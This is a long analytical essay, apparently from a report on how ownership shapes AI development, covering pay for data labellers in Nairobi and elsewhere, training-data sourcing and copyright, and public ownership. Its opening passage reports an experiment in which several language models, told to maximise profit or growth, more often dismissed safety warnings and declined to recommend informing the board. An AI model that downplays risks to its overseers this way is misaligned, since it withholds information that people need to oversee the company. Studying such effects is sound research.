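Each model acted as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. It read one of three documents, each containing an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, and a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In some trials, the model also received an instruction that its main objective was to maximise profitability, with a warning against both needless alarms and missed risks. A second version of the instruction spelled out the consequences of each mistake. There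 were 3,600 trials, 50 for each combination of model, document and instruction.

The profit instruction made models accept the reassuring explanation 6.8 percentage points more often and reduced how often they recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5% of cases. The second version had smaller effects, of 5.4 and 8.4 points. The models' written reasoning mentioned the risk more than 99% of the time, but under the profit instruction they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it.

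Individual models differed widely from the average. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became more than 15 points more likely to dismiss the concern, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. These differences don't match the developers' forms of ownership, although one model per developer is very little evidence.

So then tried other objectives on four of the models, without the warning about needless alarms.

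| Objective | Increase in dismissed concerns (percentage points) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise growth | 9.7 | Unlikely |
| Maximise efficiency | 9.7 | Unlikely |
| Maximise profit | 8.3 | Unlikely |
| Use sound business judgment | 7.2 | Unlikely |
| Serve stakeholders | 6.4 | Borderline |
| Profit and safety together | 6.4 | Borderline |
| Reasonable diligence | 6.1 | Borderline |
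| Safety only | 0.6 | Very likely |

Telling a model to serve stakeholders had nearly the same effect as telling it to maximise profit, so a gentler description of the company's purpose apparently doesn't solve the problem.

So argues that the models weren't simply obeying, because an equally forceful safety instruction had no effect. A simpler possible explanation is that this instruction added nothing new, because every model had already received company policies telling it to report worrying safety trends to the board.

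The experiment has other limits. Each trial used a single document, and the effect disappeared when the danger was obvious. One of the five statistical methods, which allows for the small number of models, gives a 6% probability that chance alone would produce an effect this large. All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. In a small follow-up, giving o4-mini more time to reason cut the effect from about 20 points to 3, so newer models that reason for longer may be less susceptible.

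## Who sets the pay and conditions of data workers

Shares and bonuses influence an AI developer's own staff, but most of the people who label, rate and check its data work for other companies. Critics say that profit-seeking owners keep these workers' pay low. Whether the critics are right depends on who sets pay along the chain of companies from the developer to the worker.

### From an order to a wage

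A developer decides what data its model needs, such as thousands of passages labelled as hateful or harmless, and usually passes the work to a supplier. Some suppliers are outsourcing firms that employ people in offices. Others are crowdwork platforms, where people work online as independent contractors and are paid for each task only if the client accepts the result.

| Condition | Who mostly decides | How |
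|---|---|---|
| Price of the work | Developer and supplier | Their contract sets a rate per hour or per task |
| Wages | Supplier | It divides the price between pay, other costs and profit |
| Speed | Supplier, under the developer's deadline | Daily quotas and accuracy targets |
| Exposure to disturbing material | Developer, then supplier | The developer chooses the material, and the supplier arranges breaks and counselling |
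| Secrecy | Both | Developers rarely name their suppliers, and suppliers make workers sign confidentiality agreements |
| Job security | Both | The developer can end the order, and the supplier decides how long workers' contracts last |

Silva mapped this market for the Dutch research organisation SOMO in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers, and Amazon alone appears to use 18. The suppliers depend on far fewer clients, and one client sometimes provides as much as 48% of a supplier's revenue. The map relies on public information, so the true number of suppliers is probably higher.

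A developer with this much choice can push pay down without mentioning wages. Suppose every supplier has costs of $6 an hour apart from wages. A supplier that pays its workers $2 an hour can charge $8, while one that pays $4 has to charge $10. A developer that sees no difference in the labels will choose the cheaper supplier. The higher-paying supplier can win only if its labels are visibly better, or if the developer requires every bidder to pay a minimum wage.

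Short contracts weaken workers' position further. Suppliers can lose a client quickly, so they avoid hiring people for longer than an order lasts. A worker whose contract ends in three months has good reason not to ask for a raise or complain about a quota.

Workers who win a raise can lose the work soon after. American workers at Appen, an Australian supplier, trained the Google model now called Gemini, and in 2023 they won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and said it would move the work to new suppliers. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and there is no proof that it ended the contract because of the raise. But other suppliers could easily conclude that raising pay is risky.

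### OpenAI's contract in Nairobi

The best-documented order for data work is OpenAI's late 2021 order with Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed it for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using contracts, payslips and interviews with four workers. OpenAI needed labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a filter for ChatGPT. It signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, and about three dozen people did the work.

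OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. After tax, the most junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior ones who checked their work up to $2. Workers therefore took home between 11% and 16% of the hourly rate OpenAI agreed to pay.

Sama disputes some of this. It put take-home pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, or 12% to 30% of the $12.50 price, but wouldn't say which jobs paid the most. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of the project's quality analysts and team leaders. The gap between the price and the wages was therefore not all profit, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to work out how much of it was.

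Three of the four workers Perrigo interviewed said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages, some longer than 1,000 words, in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. All four said the material had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

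Neither OpenAI nor Sama was an ordinary profit-seeking business. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and returns to OpenAI's investors were capped. Sama had started as a nonprofit but was by then a for-profit company, and it raised $70 million from investors in 2021. It was also a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label is separate from the legal status of a public benefit corporation.

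At about the same time, Sama also moderated posts in Nairobi for Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg controls. Its Facebook moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour, about the same as its labellers for OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled. Nonprofit control made no obvious difference to pay, though this is a rough comparison of only two clients, and the jobs were different.

Competition between developers doesn't explain the low pay well either, because OpenAI could have written a higher wage into the contract at little cost. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Adding another $1.32 an hour to take-home pay would have cost about $21,000, plus tax. By the time Perrigo's article came out, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

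I think the Nairobi case is good evidence that a public mission doesn't automatically extend to a supplier's workers. It is weaker evidence about what a nonprofit owner could achieve if it prioritized those workers' pay.

### What happened to Sama

Sama stopped working for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers gave them another reason, a critical TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. The decision protected the labellers from the harmful material, but most moved to work without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

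Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, cutting about 200 jobs, but kept labelling data for Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta ended that contract in April 2026. Sama tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), then gave notice to 1,108 people, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce. Sama attributed the loss of the contract to changes in its client's programmes. HapaKenya (2026) notes speculation that Meta was retreating after a damning investigation by The Oversight Lab. Kenya's data protection regulator had separately confirmed in March that it was investigating possible privacy violations involving Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

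*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was closing down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits, but it had just lost its main client and so was poorly placed to pay for them.

### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores suppliers out of ten, with up to two points for each principle. A company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first. Fairwork (2025) lowered Sama's score from 5 to 3.

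| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama in 2023 | Sama in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Local minimum wage | Local living wage | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | Safe work | Paid leave and a safety net | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | Clear and lawful terms | Secure employment | 1 | 1 |
| Management | Fair treatment | Clear data rules and appeals | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | Freedom to organise | Democratic governance | 0 | 0 |

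In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama points partly for promises, but in 2025 it counted a promise only if it had led to real improvements, so the lower score doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork found some progress, though it couldn't confirm whether Sama had kept 7 of its 24 promises. During the second assessment, Sama made or promised another 22 changes, such as paying workers for compulsory meetings.

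Sama lost Fairwork's living-wage point because its calculation of workers' needs left out the cost of feeding their dependants. It had raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. Fairwork also criticised "benching", in which people whose contracts have ended wait without pay for a possible new one. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years.

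Sama didn't let Fairwork visit its offices or survey its whole workforce, so for its assessment Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, other contacts and social media. People with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. Fairwork also withholds a point when evidence is missing, even if the company might meet the standard.

Other certificates can give a very different impression. In June 2025, months before the Fairwork result, Sama (2025) announced that B Lab had recertified it with a score 19.9 points higher than before. B Lab also assesses things like environmental impact, so a company can raise its score without paying a living wage. Fairwork now awards two certificates of its own. According to its report on the Estonian supplier Tinkogroup (Fairwork, 2026), a company gets the first while Fairwork is still assessing risks, and the second once follow-up audits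 confirm lasting improvements. Buyers should therefore give the first one little weight.

Sama isn't unusual. Silva found that Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 suppliers on SOMO's map, and all four scored below 5. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none a living wage. Appen says it has since introduced pay rates at or above the local minimum wage.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026) identified 17 data-work firms and found operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Most of the clients were North American or European. The researchers and the African Content Moderators Union also surveyed 81 workers, not all of whom answered every question.

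Of those who reported their pay, 72% earned $500 a month or less, compared with average earnings of $590 in Kenya. About a quarter had contracts shorter than three months, and 11% had no contract. When asked about problems at work, 89% mentioned low pay and 83% mentioned fear of reprisals for speaking up. The union distributed the survey, and most respondents were former moderators in Kenya, so the percentages can't be applied to African data workers in general.

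Some workers have used European privacy law to get documents their employers never gave them. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, and it can cover workers in Africa if the company has a legal presence in the European Union or moves their data through it. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former moderators send requests to Sama and to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. Four received contracts or appointment letters, and the two who had worked for Sama also received their confidentiality agreements.

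The documents show how suppliers keep flexibility over workers' duties and length of employment. Teleperformance's contracts called the workers customer service representatives, although they also moderated content, and allowed managers to change their duties. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for a week, then for three months. None of the documents included a warning about traumatic material. Sama's confidentiality agreements lasted five years after the job ended and covered information about employees, which could stop workers from comparing hours and targets, as people normally do when they form a union.

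Five people are far too few to measure how common these terms are. But the documents came from the companies, so they are stronger evidence than recollections. Other workers can also use the same method.

### Better pay for experts

As models have improved, developers have also begun to need labels from doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor, an American platform that recruits such people, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That is over 40 times what OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi took home. Experts have other well-paid work, so a platform has to offer them high pay.

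Higher pay hasn't brought job security. In November 2025 Mercor reportedly ended a project on which about 5,000 people earned $21 an hour, then offered many of them similar work at $16. Workers have also sued Scale AI and Surge AI, two other American suppliers, arguing that the companies avoided paying for all their time by wrongly treating them as independent contractors.

Workers at GlobalLogic rated and corrected Gemini's answers for Google. Silva notes media reports from September 2025 that some had lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. According to WIRED, highly qualified raters earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic employed them directly, but $18 to $22 for the same work if they were hired through another contractor. Those hired through the contractor earned about a third less, even though the client and country were the same.

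### Suppliers with different owners

Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, is the clearest alternative to the usual supplier. TIME reported in 2023 that it sold data to large technology companies at market prices and paid workers at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. When it resold their data, it passed the proceeds on to them. To spread the work, it capped each person's earnings at about $1,500, roughly the average annual income in India, and then offered the work to someone else.

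Most people earned far less than that limit. By mid-2023 Karya had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people, an average of about $27 each, or little more than five hours' work at $5 an hour. At its 2025 minimum salary, Sama would have paid its roughly 3,000 Kenyan workers the same total in a little over a month. Karya has shown that a supplier can pay poor people well while charging market prices, but not that it can provide thousands of them with a full-time income.

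| Supplier | Owners | Evidence on pay | Main drawback for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta (49%), founders, staff and venture investors | Filipino workers reported less than the legal minimum; Scale says earnings meet or exceed it | Independent contractors, paid per task |
| Teleperformance | Stock market investors | About $230 to $280 a month in two Kenyan contracts | Vague duties and hours |
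| Sama | Private investors; certified B Corp | At least $238 a month in Kenya in 2025 | Unpaid waits between contracts, then closure |
| Karya | Nonprofit | At least $5 an hour in 2023 | Very few hours per person |

Some evidence suggests that Sama paid better than Teleperformance. The two Sama moderators whose documents Tighanimine and colleagues obtained had a salary of 40,000 shillings and an allowance of 20,000, compared with 30,000 and 36,000 shillings at Teleperformance. Both Sama moderators came from Nigeria, so the allowance may have paid for their move. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, all nine people who earned more than $500 a month had worked for Sama, but so had most of the lowest earners.

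Surge AI's founder built the company without venture capital, but it faced a lawsuit over workers' status similar to the one against Scale. Pressure from outside investors therefore can't be the only reason for such arrangements.

Ownership has affected workers more directly at Scale. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company in June 2025, Google stopped working with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's plans. Google had provided about a fifth of Scale's income, and other clients left too. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. Still, developers find it hard to trust a supplier partly owned by a rival, and the supplier's workers bear much of the risk that clients will leave.

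### Why pay is low

Local wages best explain data workers' pay. Suppliers pay what it takes to fill the job, which is much less in Nairobi than in California. When OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi earned $1.32 an hour, the legal minimum for a receptionist there was $1.52. Silva cites a Fairwork survey that found crowdworkers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better.

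An experiment at Sama shows how poor the alternatives to its jobs were. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, describes how economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly divided 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received the training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Those who received only the training had gained nothing measurable after two and a half years, so the improvement came from access to the jobs, which paid about $301 a month with benefits.

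This is strong evidence that jobs at Sama made people better off, even if the pay was low by international standards. It is also some evidence that the company's mission had an effect, since Sama deliberately recruited from poor neighbourhoods. But donors had heavily subsidised Sama for its first eight years, and the study took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract. It couldn't measure the effects of more than 1,000 people losing the same kind of job at once.

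Buyer power explains data workers' job insecurity better than it explains their hourly wage. Meta and Google could each cut off a large part of a supplier's income with one decision, and workers lost their jobs when they did. In Nairobi, however, OpenAI paid Sama several times the workers' hourly wage, so OpenAI's price alone didn't force Sama to pay so little. A supplier that fears losing its client may still keep wages low to survive a gap between orders.

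Weak labour law makes these terms easier to impose. Sama paid no severance when a fixed-term contract ended without renewal. According to Fairwork, Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for violations of workers' rights, and 35 workers went to court to challenge it. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side. But workers in the United States and Ireland have also complained of insecurity and low pay, so stricter laws would probably not be enough unless workers also had more bargaining power.

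The profit motive matters mainly because it gives an owner no reason to pay more than the market requires. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation, in which participants described business incentives that lead to underinvestment and exploitative labour practices. That description fits Meta well. But OpenAI bought labour on much the same terms with a nonprofit in charge, while Karya chose to pay more. An owner without a profit motive is free to pay data workers better, but may not choose to.

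### What unions and lawsuits have changed

Daniel Motaung tried to organise a union among Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019 and lost his job. Vota cites TIME's report that Sama accused him in his dismissal letter of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. If TIME describes the letter accurately, Sama was protecting its contract with Facebook, which would make buyer power an obstacle to organising as well as to better pay.

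Kenyan workers have since founded the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association. Their clearest achievements so far are publicity, evidence and lawsuits. Sama adopted a policy on freedom of association, but by late 2025 it had not recognised an independent workers' body or begun negotiating a collective agreement. Workers told Fairwork they were still afraid to organise. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, which trains AI for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition, higher pay, and better leave and redundancy terms.

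The most important legal question is whether the client is legally responsible for conditions at its supplier. Meta has argued that it wasn't responsible for Kenyan moderators because another company employed them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the country's courts could hear the moderators' claims against Meta, but it didn't decide whether the claims were justified. The dispute over who is accountable for the moderators' mental health was still going on in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

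Former moderators are seeking far more than a supplier could pay. HapaKenya puts their claims at more than $1.6 billion, and Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. With Sama in liquidation, a judgment against it alone might bring the workers very little. Meta could pay in full, and a judgment against it would give every developer that outsources data work a financial reason to check how its suppliers treat people.

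## Whether ownership changes how training data are obtained

Data workers earn little, but most people whose writing, pictures and conversations are used to train AI models earn nothing from it, and usually nobody asked their permission. More data improves a model and brings its developer more revenue, at the expense of authors and users. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wage rates, would cost billions of dollars.

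Most training text comes from public web pages. Copyright still covers most of these pages, and whether a developer may train on them without permission depends on the country. A developer that downloads pirated works may break the law even before it trains on them. Privacy law and the developer's terms of service determine what it may do with its users' conversations.

### The price of pirated books

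In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Some objectors argued the settlement was too small.

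An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. The authors won money because of how Anthropic got their books, so an author whose book it bought second-hand and scanned has no claim under this ruling.

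If second-hand copies cost $20 each, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 pirated books for about $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Its settlement cost more than 150 times that purchase price, but equals only about two and a half weeks of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

American law explains much of the size of the settlement. A court can normally award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work, so a trial could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion. Britain and Germany have no such set range. The settlement excludes books that were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which is one reason it covers far fewer books than the seven million pirated copies Alsup counted.

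Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, although its trust didn't exist yet. According to Alsup's ruling, the company later became less keen, for legal reasons, to train on pirated copies, and in 2024 it began buying and scanning print books.

Other courts may decide differently, and dozens of similar cases are under way. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, which had also downloaded pirated books. The writers who sued had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their work.

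### Training on conversations

Developers can learn from chats what people want from a model and where it fails, which they can't learn from web pages. The table lists the main consumer terms at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Does it train on chats by default? | Can users refuse? | How long does it keep chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, in the settings | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
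| Anthropic | Yes, through a switch that is already on when users first see it | Yes | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Yes, for adults | Yes, by turning off the activity history | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read; 72 hours with the history off |
| Meta | Yes | Only where the law gives a right to object, as in the European Union | No fixed period |

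All four developers chose the same default, although different kinds of owner control them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft apparently chose it too.

Until August 2025, Anthropic was the exception because it didn't train on consumers' chats unless they agreed. It then switched to the arrangement in the table, although its legal form hadn't changed. The company said that the data would help it build safer and more capable models. That is probably true, but it was also true before the switch, so it doesn't explain the timing. The most likely explanation is that its rivals were already training on their users' chats.

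OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train on business customers' data by default, which is better than the terms they give consumers. A bank that dislikes the terms can take a large contract elsewhere, while a consumer who leaves costs the developer perhaps $20 a month. Each developer has the same owner in both cases, so the difference comes from the customer's bargaining power.

### Nonprofits that collected the web

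Much of the web text that companies train on came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It copies billions of web pages in each crawl and gives the archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation report (Baack, 2024), examined 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had used a filtered version of the archive.

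LAION, a German nonprofit, searched Common Crawl's archive for images with captions and in 2022 published a list of 5.85 billion of them, called LAION-5B. Stability AI, a British company, helped pay for the list and used it to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

The writer Andy Baio called this arrangement "data laundering" in 2022. A nonprofit collects the material for research, where the law is more lenient, and a company then uses the result to build a product. When artists complain, the company can say that the dataset came from the nonprofit, and the nonprofit can say that it sells nothing. LAION replies that it published only an index to the internet, made up of links and captions. That is accurate, but anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the pictures, and LAION itself downloaded them to check that the captions matched.

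A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION over one of his pictures and lost in a Hamburg court in 2024. The court held that LAION's copying counted as research even though companies later used the free dataset. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025.

European copyright law makes it easier for nonprofit research organisations than for companies to obtain data without permission. Website owners can forbid companies to copy their material for data analysis, but they can't forbid these organisations to do so. To limit abuse, the exception excludes organisations where a company has decisive influence and gets preferential access to the results. A company can still benefit from the exception by using a dataset that everyone can download, because no one has preferential access to it.

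In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive contained paywalled newspaper articles and still held material that publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and then hide it with a program that runs in the browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run that program, so it saves the whole text. Common Crawl says that it never logs in to sites or breaks through paywalls, and that it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell automated visitors to stay away.

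This defence is incomplete. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) points out that Common Crawl follows a site's crawling preferences only as they stand when it visits. Few site owners knew of AI crawlers before 2023, and many have blocked them since, but older copies of their pages remain in the archive. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. A nonprofit can't distribute profits, but it can still serve the companies that fund it, and authors neither fund nor use Common Crawl.

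### Honouring refusals after the fact

Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English web domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013, including pages collected before the block. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. The team trained the first models on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in 1,811 languages.

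To measure how such deletions affect performance, Fan and colleagues trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters, some on all the text and others only on text from sites that hadn't opted out. On ten tests of general knowledge, the models trained on all the text averaged 42.5% and those trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

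The deletions did reduce performance in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material. Restoring blocked medical pages late in training raised the score on a test of biomedical questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a broader test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The restricted models also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to fool them. Three of the paper's researchers lead the Apertus project, so they had an interest in finding that the deletions did little harm. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model as large as the leading ones.

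Opting out is still much weaker than consent. Apertus may use any site without a readable robots.txt file, and only the site's operator controls that file, so a journalist or forum user can't opt out alone. Deleting a site's text also doesn't remove copies published elsewhere. Before the deletions, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-token passage with the New York Times site, and afterwards 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished its articles. All of Apertus's English web text comes from Common Crawl, and most of the people who wrote that text never gave permission.

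Apertus is also slow to act on later requests to delete personal data. In its notes for a newer model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI promises to update its filters after such requests and to release new versions at least twice a year, but anyone who keeps an old copy still has the old data.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version keeps the retroactive rule, and concede that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish the model but not the data. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), one Swiss engineer estimates that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release, and two people who build on Apertus say its data rules contribute to the gap. The experiments suggest that the opt-outs themselves contribute little. Less computing power, less refinement after the main training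 and the lack of privately licensed data are more likely causes.

Apertus's developers also lacked users to learn from. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added the model to its chatbot, Lumo, where conversations stay private unless a user chooses to send anonymised feedback. In *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), one of the project's leaders calls real-world feedback "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". If few users volunteer, Apertus's developers will learn more slowly than those that collect chats by default.

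### Using only what authors have released

EleutherAI, an American nonprofit, and its partners set a stricter rule for the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection of text from 30 sources. They included only works in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. The collection contains government documents, old books, open research papers, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

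Checking the licences took a lot of work, because people often repost copyrighted material with an open licence they had no right to give. For web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 crawls for Creative Commons licences, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand. They dropped whole sources whose licence labels they didn't trust. They admit that an author who chose an open licence years ago may never have thought of AI.

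Two models with 7 billion parameters trained on this text performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used unlicensed text and similar computing power, though those Llama models date from 2023. At roughly four bytes a token, the 8 terabytes of text contain about 2 trillion tokens, while Apertus used 15 trillion. Openly licensed text may therefore be enough to train a modest model but not a large one.

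Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit, publishes its training data for anyone to inspect, but the people whose writing it uses haven't necessarily agreed. Kandpal and colleagues note that the licence on Dolma, Ai2's collection of 3 trillion tokens, covers the collection but not the documents in it. By April 2024, sites that had blocked crawlers accounted for 5% to 7% of the text in Dolma and two similar collections. Because Ai2's data are public, authors can check whether their work is included, which they can't do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's data.

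### Bargaining together

The news experiment helps explain why authors have little bargaining power. If a developer can drop 1,158 publishers without making its model measurably worse, no single publisher can charge much for its articles. Publishers could charge more if they all negotiated together, along with the sites that repeat their stories. Medical publishers are in a stronger position because their material is harder to replace.

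A data cooperative tries to create this collective power. Its members pool their data, vote on who may use the data and on what terms, and share any income. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, lets people choose which studies to contribute to, and doesn't pay them. It shows that members can control their data, but medical studies need far less data than a language model does.

A cooperative could give book authors a worthwhile income, but forum users would mainly gain a say in its decisions. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a three-year licence for AI training at $5,000 a book. Authors could refuse, and those who accepted would receive half the fee. The same year Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. That money went to the company, but if it had been divided equally among Reddit's roughly 73 million daily users, each would have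 received about 80 cents a year.

The Mozilla Data Collective, which the Mozilla Foundation launched in 2025, gives communities a say in how their data are used without requiring them to form a cooperative. Each contributor sets the terms for its own dataset and can limit who downloads it. The platform had more than 300 datasets around its launch, many of them recordings of languages that commercial developers neglect. Scarcity strengthens contributors' position, since a developer that wants data in a rare language can't get it by crawling more of the web.

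| Source | Size | Consent rule | Measured cost in performance | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 15 trillion tokens at first | Uses public pages unless the site has opted out, even later | Almost none in small models, except in areas such as medicine | Swiss public institutions |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Public domain or open licence only | Matches 2023 models of the same size and similar computing power | Nonprofits, universities, companies and a US national laboratory, through their researchers |
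| Ai2's Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | Public pages; later opt-outs don't count | None reported | Ai2, mainly from donations and grants |
| Mozilla Data Collective | More than 300 datasets | Each contributor sets the terms | None reported | The Mozilla Foundation and contributors |
| Data cooperatives | Small | Members decide | None reported | Members, grants and fees from users of the data |

### Ownership, law or distance from the leaders

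Ownership is a poor predictor of whether developers use pirated books. EleutherAI included Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, in the Pile, a dataset it released in 2020 when it was a group of volunteers without a profit motive. Companies trained on the Pile until copyright complaints forced parts of it offline. Authors also accuse OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, of downloading books from a pirate library. EleutherAI later changed its approach, after the lawsuits had started and websites had begun to block crawlers.

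The law has a clearer effect than ownership on how developers obtain training data. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. It resumed in 2025 with a form that let Europeans opt out. Meta did not offer Americans this form, although Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company in both places.

But the law doesn't explain Apertus's retroactive rule, which goes further than most developers think they have to. Apertus's community lead tells Ibrahim that it wasn't meant to rival ChatGPT. A public project can finish two years behind and still be useful. The canton of Ticino, for example, has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. A company with investors to satisfy might not survive being that far behind. Ownership seems to matter most here, because public funders can tolerate weaker results in return for stricter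 rules.

However, developers that limit the data they use don't always fall behind. Apple, an ordinary shareholder company, lets websites opt out of its crawler, and so does OpenAI. If retroactive opt-outs reduce a large model's performance as little as they reduced that of small models, OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt them and remain competitive. Competition is a better excuse for training on chats without asking first, because a developer that asks may get much less data than its rivals.

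## What public ownership would change

Switzerland can hold Apertus to strict data rules because nobody expects the model to make money. But paying for Apertus gives the Swiss state no say over OpenAI or Google. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would create public ownership on a much larger scale by transferring half of every big American AI company to a public fund.

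Governments can take part in AI in several ways, which give them very different rights.

| Arrangement | State's claim on profits | What the state can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing centre | None | Who uses the computers, and for what | CalCompute in California (planned) |
| Public developer | Any surplus | How its own models are trained, tested and released | Apertus |
| Stake in a private company | In proportion to its shares | Little with 10% of the votes; with 50%, it can block any decision | The US government's 10% of the chipmaker Intel; the Sanders bill |
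| Full nationalisation | Everything | Everything, including whether to stop | None among the leading AI developers |

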